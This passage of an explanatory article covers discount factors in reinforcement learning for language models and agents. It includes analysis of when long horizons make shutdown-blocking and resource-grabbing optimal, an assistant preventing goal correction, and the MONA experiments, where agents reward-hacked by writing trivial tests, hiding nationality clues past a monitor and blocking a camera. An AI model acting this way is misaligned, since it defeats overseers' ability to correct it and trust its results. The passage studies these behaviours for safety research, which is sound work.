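| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Olympiad, Phi-4 | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Olympiad, Qwen2.5 14B | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |
| AIME 2025, Phi-4 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5 14B | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |

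The evidence is strongest for GSM8K and MATH, where each score is an average over three training runs with ten evaluations each. Answers became 13% to 22% shorter and accuracy hardly changed. On the Olympiad problems, Phi-4's answers became a third shorter, but its accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

The gain on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, is much less certain. Each model was tested five times on the same 30 problems, and Phi-4's scores correspond to 21 and 29 correct answers in 150 attempts, a difference of 1.6 problems per evaluation. With 30 problems, a score of 14% has a standard error of about 6 points. Repeating the test adds little information, because a model that always picks its most likely token should give nearly the same answers each time. The five evaluations are therefore little evidence of how the models would do on other problems, or of how much the result would vary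 between training runs.

All the models in the table were ordinary instruction-following models whose answers averaged at most about 1,300 tokens, so the savings may differ for models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens. The experiments compare discounting only with undiscounted training, so they do not show whether it works better than other ways of penalising length. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ further continued to shorten the answers but could reduce accuracy.

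### What happens to gamma in GRPO

Ayoub and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an advantage of

(its reward − the group's mean reward)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so it needs no learned value function. Training makes every token in the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

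If every answer in the group is correct and γ is 1, all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If γ is below 1, the rewards differ only because the lengths differ. The table shows the advantages of four correct answers from the same group:

| Gamma per token | 400 tokens | 600 tokens | 800 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
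| 0.99999 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| 0.9999 | 1.35 | 0.44 | −0.46 | −1.33 |
| 0.999 | 1.43 | 0.35 | −0.53 | −1.25 |

The gap between the highest and lowest reward is only 0.006 at a γ of 0.99999 and 0.30 at 0.999, yet the advantages are almost the same. When γ is near 1, the reward is about 1 − (1 − γ)K. Both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation are then proportional to 1 − γ, which cancels. The advantage becomes roughly

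(mean length − K)/(standard deviation of the lengths)

which does not contain γ at all. Code usually adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantages do fade once 1 − γ is small enough, but only then.

When a group also contains wrong answers, the pressure toward shorter answers still depends on γ. Suppose two answers are correct, with 400 and 1,000 tokens, and two are wrong. The shorter correct answer's advantage exceeds the longer one's by 0.01 at a γ of 0.99999, 0.12 at 0.9999 and 1.08 at 0.999. Lowering γ therefore strengthens the pressure mainly on questions the model sometimes gets wrong, since on questions it always gets right the pressure is strong at all three settings.

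This can reverse the theorem's order of priorities. Suppose a 500-token answer is right 99% of the time and a 1,000-token answer is always right. At a γ of 0.99999, their discounted values are 0.985 and 0.990, so the longer answer is better. In a group with four answers of each length, there is a 96% chance that all eight are correct, in which case the short answers get an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1. When a short answer fails, the average advantage of the four short ones is only about −0.4. The short answers therefore have an average advantage of about 0.95 across all groups, so training favours them even though they have the lower discounted value. With this even split, short answers would have to fail about a quarter of the time before their average advantage became negative.

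Leaving out the division by the standard deviation fixes this, because the average advantages then follow the discounted values. Moving γ closer to 1 does not, apart from the effect of the small constant. Selecting γ by training accuracy, as Ayoub and colleagues did, offers some protection, since it rejects settings that measurably reduce accuracy.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) criticises discounting before normalisation because groups of long answers and groups of short ones end up on different scales. The calculation above supports this for groups with both right and wrong answers, but in all-correct groups the division largely removes the difference in scale. The paper describes two alternatives. GRPO-LEAD measures each answer's length relative to the others in its group before calculating the reward, while GRPO-λ applies a decay over token positions after normalisation. The paper's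 own method keeps the factor γ^K but uses a separate base reward and discount for each mode of reasoning.

*SHAPE* (2026) instead divides the reasoning into segments and gives longer segments a lower discount factor, down to a fixed minimum. It includes a proof that any correct solution earns more in total than any incorrect one. That does not rule out a loss of accuracy. With a reward of γ^K, a correct answer also always earns more than an incorrect one, because γ^K is above 0, but a γ of 0.999 still favoured the answer that was right half the time.

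### Discounting by turn

A language model that works as an agent alternates between writing and receiving results, for instance from a search engine or a program it has run. Each exchange is a turn, and a designer can discount by turn instead of by token. If a turn takes 10,000 tokens, a γ of 0.4 per turn reduces a later reward about as much as 0.99991 per token. But unlike discounting by token, discounting by turn doesn't penalize extra reasoning within a turn, so an agent can reduce the discount by doing more in each turn and taking fewer turns.

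In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often apply GRPO to agents by treating the whole interaction as one action, which in effect fixes γ at 1. GRPO can still be used with a lower γ, because a designer could multiply the final reward by γ for each turn, as Ayoub and colleagues do for tokens. Liu and colleagues used another policy-gradient method to train a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with feedback on whether the number was higher or lower. Lower values of γ led to fewer turns and moved the agent towards binary search. They give the optimum as log₂ 50, or about 5.6 turns, but binary search averages about 4.9 turns, because a guess can be right before the search is complete, and it never needs more than six.

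Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a search agent that takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. If the agent answers correctly after T steps with a reward of r, step i receives

r × γ^(T − i)

Moonshot AI did this to encourage shorter searches, since the early actions of a short successful search earn more than those of a long one. The announcement specifies only that γ is between 0 and 1. The formula matches the usual policy-gradient update, which leaves out the outer factor of γ^i that would discount later decisions. Including it would give every step the same weight, r × γ^T. Ayoub and colleagues use this second form, giving every token in an answer the same discounted reward.

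Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin-32B*, used γ for a different purpose. They trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors and to improve them over several turns. A correct program scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference program, and an incorrect one scores 0. The reward for each turn is its own score plus the discounted scores of all later turns. The table applies this formula to a five-turn example from their post:

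| Turn | Speed relative to reference | Score | Reward, gamma 0.4 | Reward, gamma 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 2.98 | 8.62 |
| 2 | 4.27 | 4.57 | 5.20 | 9.64 |
| 3 | Failed | 0 | 1.59 | 6.34 |
| 4 | Failed | 0 | 3.96 | 7.93 |
| 5 | 9.61 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 |

With γ at 0, the two failed turns would receive no reward, although they were attempts at the optimisation that succeeded on the fifth turn. Giving every turn the best score in the sequence would reward them as much as the successful turn. A γ of 0.4 gives them some credit, most of it to the turn just before the success.

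*Kevin* (2025), a later paper by the same group, compares γ values of 0.4 and 0.8, and compares summing the discounted scores with taking their maximum. The model trained using the sum and a γ of 0.4 improved most over eight turns, and the final training run used this setting with four turns per task. Baronio and colleagues had expected the maximum to work better, because they judge a sequence by its fastest correct program. Their results support 0.4 as a planning discount factor for this task, but they tested only one other value. The number of turns was fixed, so γ gave the model no reason to finish early. A direct penalty on response length made performance worse.

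*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) combines turn-level discounting with GRPO. The method calculates a discounted return for each turn, then normalises the returns of all turns together. Suppose every answer is correct after three turns and γ is 0.9. The returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the first turns get an advantage of −1.20 and the last turns 1.25, although all of them led to a correct answer. This offset is the same for every first turn written from the same prompt, so it cancels on average, but it adds noise. If some correct answers take fewer turns, their first turns have higher returns, which favours finishing early.

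Ding and colleagues report that choosing the right γ is crucial. Their method scored an average of 51.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 49.8% for GRPO. This comparison does not isolate the effect of discounting, because their method also gave partial credit for wrong answers whose code resembled that of correct ones.

Two papers from October 2026 assign credit across both turns and tokens. *VETTA* (2026) has one discount factor for turns and another for tokens. The turn-level advantage sets the overall credit for a response, and the token-level estimates adjust how that credit is divided within it. The token sequence leaves out text from the environment, so a long search result does not add to the discount. The objective in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is the undiscounted reward at the end of the task.

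## Does a longer horizon make unwanted strategies optimal?

Some strategies lower an agent's reward at first but raise it later, through behaviour its designer does not want. For example, an agent might collect more resources than its task needs, or stop people from switching it off. Raising γ can make such a strategy optimal, but this also depends on the rewards and on what the agent can do.

### When a sacrifice pays off

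Suppose an agent can give up c now to earn an extra d at every step from the next one onwards. The extra reward is worth γd + γ²d + γ³d + …, or γd/(1 − γ), which is more than c exactly when

γ > c/(c + d)

Equivalently, the effective horizon must be longer than 1 + c/d steps, one more than the agent needs to make up the lost reward c.

The same formula applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, but an operator is about to switch it off, and it will then receive nothing. If blocking the switch reduces the agent's reward by 5, then c is 5 and d is 1. If the operator has only a 1% chance of acting, the expected gain falls to 0.01 per step.

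| Action | Cost now | Expected gain per later step | Worthwhile when gamma exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire a very useful resource | 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Acquire a slightly useful resource | 10 | 0.1 | 0.990 |
| Block a certain shutdown | 5 | 1 | 0.833 |
| Block a shutdown with a 1% chance | 5 | 0.01 | 0.998 |

This calculation assumes that the agent can take such an action, that the action works, and that the benefit lasts forever. For many tasks, d is zero. For example, an agent that earns only one reward, for finishing its task, gains nothing from staying switched on afterwards.

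The calculation also leaves out punishment. Suppose taking a resource gives a reward of −5, then 1 per step for 50 steps, after which the operator notices and imposes a penalty of 100. The agent should take the resource only if γ is between about 0.83 and 0.97. At 0.9 the penalty is too distant to change the decision, while at 0.99 it outweighs the gains. A shorter horizon can therefore make misbehaviour more attractive if the consequences come late.

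### What the theorems about power prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study how often such incentives arise across many possible reward functions. They define the power of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (optimal value of s − reward in s)

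The formula subtracts the reward in the current state because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step.

For example, let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2. If the agent can move to either of two states and stay there, the power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers. With ten states to choose from, it is 10/11.

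These numbers depend on which reward functions are averaged. If the only reward function included rewards the agent for being switched off, the switched-off state has the most power. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and form the set of all reward functions that reassign its rewards among the states. They say that one option beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every such set, the first option is better under at least as many reward functions as the second is.

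Some of their results hold at every γ. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Everything it could do behind the left door has an exact counterpart behind the right door, with the same timing, and the right door also offers something extra. If a reward function favours the left door, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that favours the right door. The right door is therefore optimal for at least half of the reward functions in each set, provided that the agent can reach the states behind the doors only by making this choice.

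The requirement for an exact counterpart is strict, and differences in timing usually violate it. Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off now or walk down a corridor for 100 steps to a room with three places where it can stay. All the rewards, including the one for being switched off, are again independent random numbers between 0 and 1. At a γ of 0.9, rewards in the room have almost no weight, so the agent is mainly comparing the switched-off state with the corridor, and each is better about half the time. If the agent instead maximises average reward, the corridor has no effect, and the best of the four places to end up is in the room three times out of four.

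The results about shutdown are for this average-reward case, which Turner and colleagues write as γ = 1. They prove that for most reward functions, an optimal agent does not end up in any one particular state if it could stay in others instead. It may still pass through that state on the way to another, but it cannot leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, for instance, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final state, while surviving leaves thousands of possibilities open. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

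Turner and colleagues leave the link between average reward and a γ slightly below 1 mostly to future work. They show that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 still does when γ is close enough to 1. For optimal behaviour in a finite MDP, part of the link follows from Blackwell optimality. If shutdown lowers the highest achievable gain, every optimal policy avoids it once γ is close enough to 1, though how close depends on the problem. If the reward per step is 0 in the corridor, 0.6 in the room and 0.5 when switched off, γ must be above about 0.998.

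### Objections and replies

Power in this sense is the ability to do well on many goals, which an agent can gain without reducing anyone else's power. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others.

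Optimal policies do not always pass through higher-power states. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This is possible because power is an average over reward functions, and a few with very high values can raise it even if going elsewhere is optimal for most of them.

Another objection is that designers do not choose reward functions at random, so a result about most ways of reassigning rewards is weak evidence about a carefully written reward function. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking, but the theorems do not measure how hard it is.

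The theorems also concern optimal policies, but trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect their main conclusions to generalise because researchers keep trying to bring learned policies closer to the optimum. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a stronger reply by replacing optimality with retargetability, meaning that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect a decision-maker towards other outcomes. If power makes many more outcomes reachable, most parameter settings direct such a decision-maker to outcomes that require power. The result covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

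This removes the need for perfect optimisation, but the prediction still requires a trained system to pursue something like its reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says the prediction applies "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

### When someone may correct the goal

A chance that people will correct the agent's goal also changes its horizon. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an assistant that does not know its true reward function. At each step there is a probability p that a person reveals it, and the assistant then follows the best policy for that reward function. Until then, its best policy is the one that is optimal for a discount factor of (1 − p)γ and a modified reward in each state:

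(1 − p) × (expected reward) + p × (average optimal value over the possible reward functions)

The new discount factor is the same as for a process that ends with probability p at each step. But the assistant keeps acting after the correction, so the modified reward includes how well it could pursue a new goal.

When γ is 0.99 and p is 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891 and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9. The shorter horizon does not weaken the assistant's incentive to gain power. Suppose two states have equal expected rewards, but one has a power of 2/3 and the other 1/2. Their average optimal values then differ by about 16.5, which contributes 1.65 to the difference in modified reward. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ordinary-reward term can contribute at most 0.9.

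In this model, keeping options open is desirable because it lets the assistant serve whatever goal the person reveals. A crate pushed into a corner, for example, may be impossible to retrieve if the person later wants it. However, the theorem assumes that the assistant cannot affect when the correction arrives. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent in a shared environment might prevent people from correcting it to pursue its current objective.

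They also tested whether a method that discourages side effects helps an agent adapt to a new goal. The method penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of random goals. The researchers used 1,000 randomly generated reward functions and corrected the goal after ten steps. The benefit depended on the task. In a grid task with a crate, the penalised agent did better than an ordinary one for 78% of the reward functions. In a task with a person walking back and forth, it did better for 49%.

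### Short-horizon training with an overseer's approval

A designer might set γ to 0, so that the agent considers only the next reward and has no reason to sacrifice it for later ones. This would prevent the unwanted investments that a long horizon can reward, but it would also prevent useful ones, so the workshop owner's software would never repair a worn machine.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to solve this by adding an overseer's judgement. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

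immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to make long-term investments, but only those that the overseer expects to be good.

In the workshop, suppose the overseer judges policies with a γ of 0.8 and knows that the optimal value is 40 for a good machine and 30 for a worn one. The approval is 0.8 × 40 = 32 for repairing a worn machine and 0.8 × 30 = 24 for running it. Adding the immediate rewards of −2 and 4 gives totals of 30 and 28, so the agent repairs the machine. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval of this kind always leads to an optimal policy.

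Approval can be useful even if the overseer's policy is poor. If the overseer never repairs, the machines are worth only 35 and 20. The totals are then 26 for repairing and 20 for running, so the agent repairs and does better than the overseer. In general, if the approval correctly reflects the value of the overseer's policy, the agent does at least as well as the overseer.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three environments:

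| Environment | Intended behaviour | What ordinary reinforcement learning learned |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Write varied tests and code that solves the problem | Write trivial tests that bad code can pass |
| Reviewing loan applications | Summarise an application without nationality, then decide | Hide clues to nationality in the summary |
| Pushing boxes on a grid | Push one box into a hole | Block a camera, then push in both boxes |

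The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. In the coding task, another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. When asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

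In the loan task, the correct answer matched the applicant's nationality every time and matched their cash flow 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and a monitoring model did not detect this. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its results.

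In both tasks, the two agents received the same rewards at each step, so the difference came from the horizon. The loan task provides little evidence about the value of approval, though, because the ordinary agent still hid the clues when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

In the grid task, an agent that planned one step ahead with accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

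MONA requires approval that does not depend on what happens after the action. In another version of the loan task, the overseer gave approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent then learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hacking returned. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. A designer therefore has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

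A drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that the overseer does not recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and recommended monitoring for reward hacking first.

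*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA in the grid task with a trained model supplying the approval. In the data released with the original paper, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent also never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

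This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can barely push a box has little chance of discovering the hack. The approval model also learned to predict hacking, which requires someone to recognise hacking in its training data. MONA is intended for cases where the overseer can't recognise it.

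### Why a low training gamma may not produce a short-sighted system

Training uses γ to determine how much a later reward strengthens an earlier action. The policy network does not contain γ and keeps whatever behaviour the training updates reinforce. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli note that treating a reward function as the agent's goal can be misleading for this reason, especially with policy-gradient methods. Treating γ as the agent's time preference can be misleading for the same reason.

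In the workshop example, always repairing is optimal at every γ above 4/7, so seeing a system always repair doesn't reveal whether it acts like an agent with a γ of 0.6 or one with a γ of 0.99. These two agents would choose differently if offered the very useful resource for a cost of 10. Training that never includes such an offer does not determine which choice the system will make.

Short-horizon training can also leave earlier habits in place. If a system has already learned to repair worn machines, training it with γ = 0 on machines that never wear out gives it no direct reason to stop. Language models begin reinforcement learning with many habits from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training on one token at a time already produces coherent paragraphs. They also acknowledge researcher Richard Ngo's objection that a model may pursue strategies that its reinforcement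 learning never directly encouraged.

An agent can learn a long strategy by chance even if its training ignores distant rewards. If the first move happens to earn a high immediate reward, training reinforces it, and the agent may later find the rest of the strategy within its short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a search for such strategies, but because it can happen, they can't prove that short-horizon training rules out long strategies.

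Other parts of the training process can have a longer horizon than γ suggests. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile only when γ is above 0.5. An agent trained with γ at 0 should therefore always defect.

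With a basic policy-gradient method, agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Many agents then cooperated, although each still learned with γ at 0. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

Selection favours cooperation here because a learner that starts defecting gains 0.5 once and then earns 0.5 less than the cooperators at every later step. It soon becomes one of the worst-performing learners, and a copy of a cooperator may replace it. The policies had only one parameter, so the agents could not have been planning ahead, and the far-sighted behaviour came from the selection process. A designer who trains several models with γ at 0 and keeps the one with the best results over a month applies similar selection.

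Q-learning with γ = 0 also sometimes led to cooperation, even without a population. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly saw the rewards for cooperating after it had just cooperated and for defecting after it had just defected. This made cooperation look better than it was. The agent learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, but only with a particular first memory and starting state. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

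Krueger and colleagues reduced unwanted cooperation by moving learners between copies of the game after every step, so that a different learner received the benefit of cooperating. Cooperation fell almost to its original level in most settings, but still reached about 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step.

The same remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where a program learned to predict which articles users would click. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and more. Moving the programs between copies of the service did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think the remedy is unsuitable there because the users in different copies grow less alike over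 time, so the best predictions for one copy may be wrong for another.
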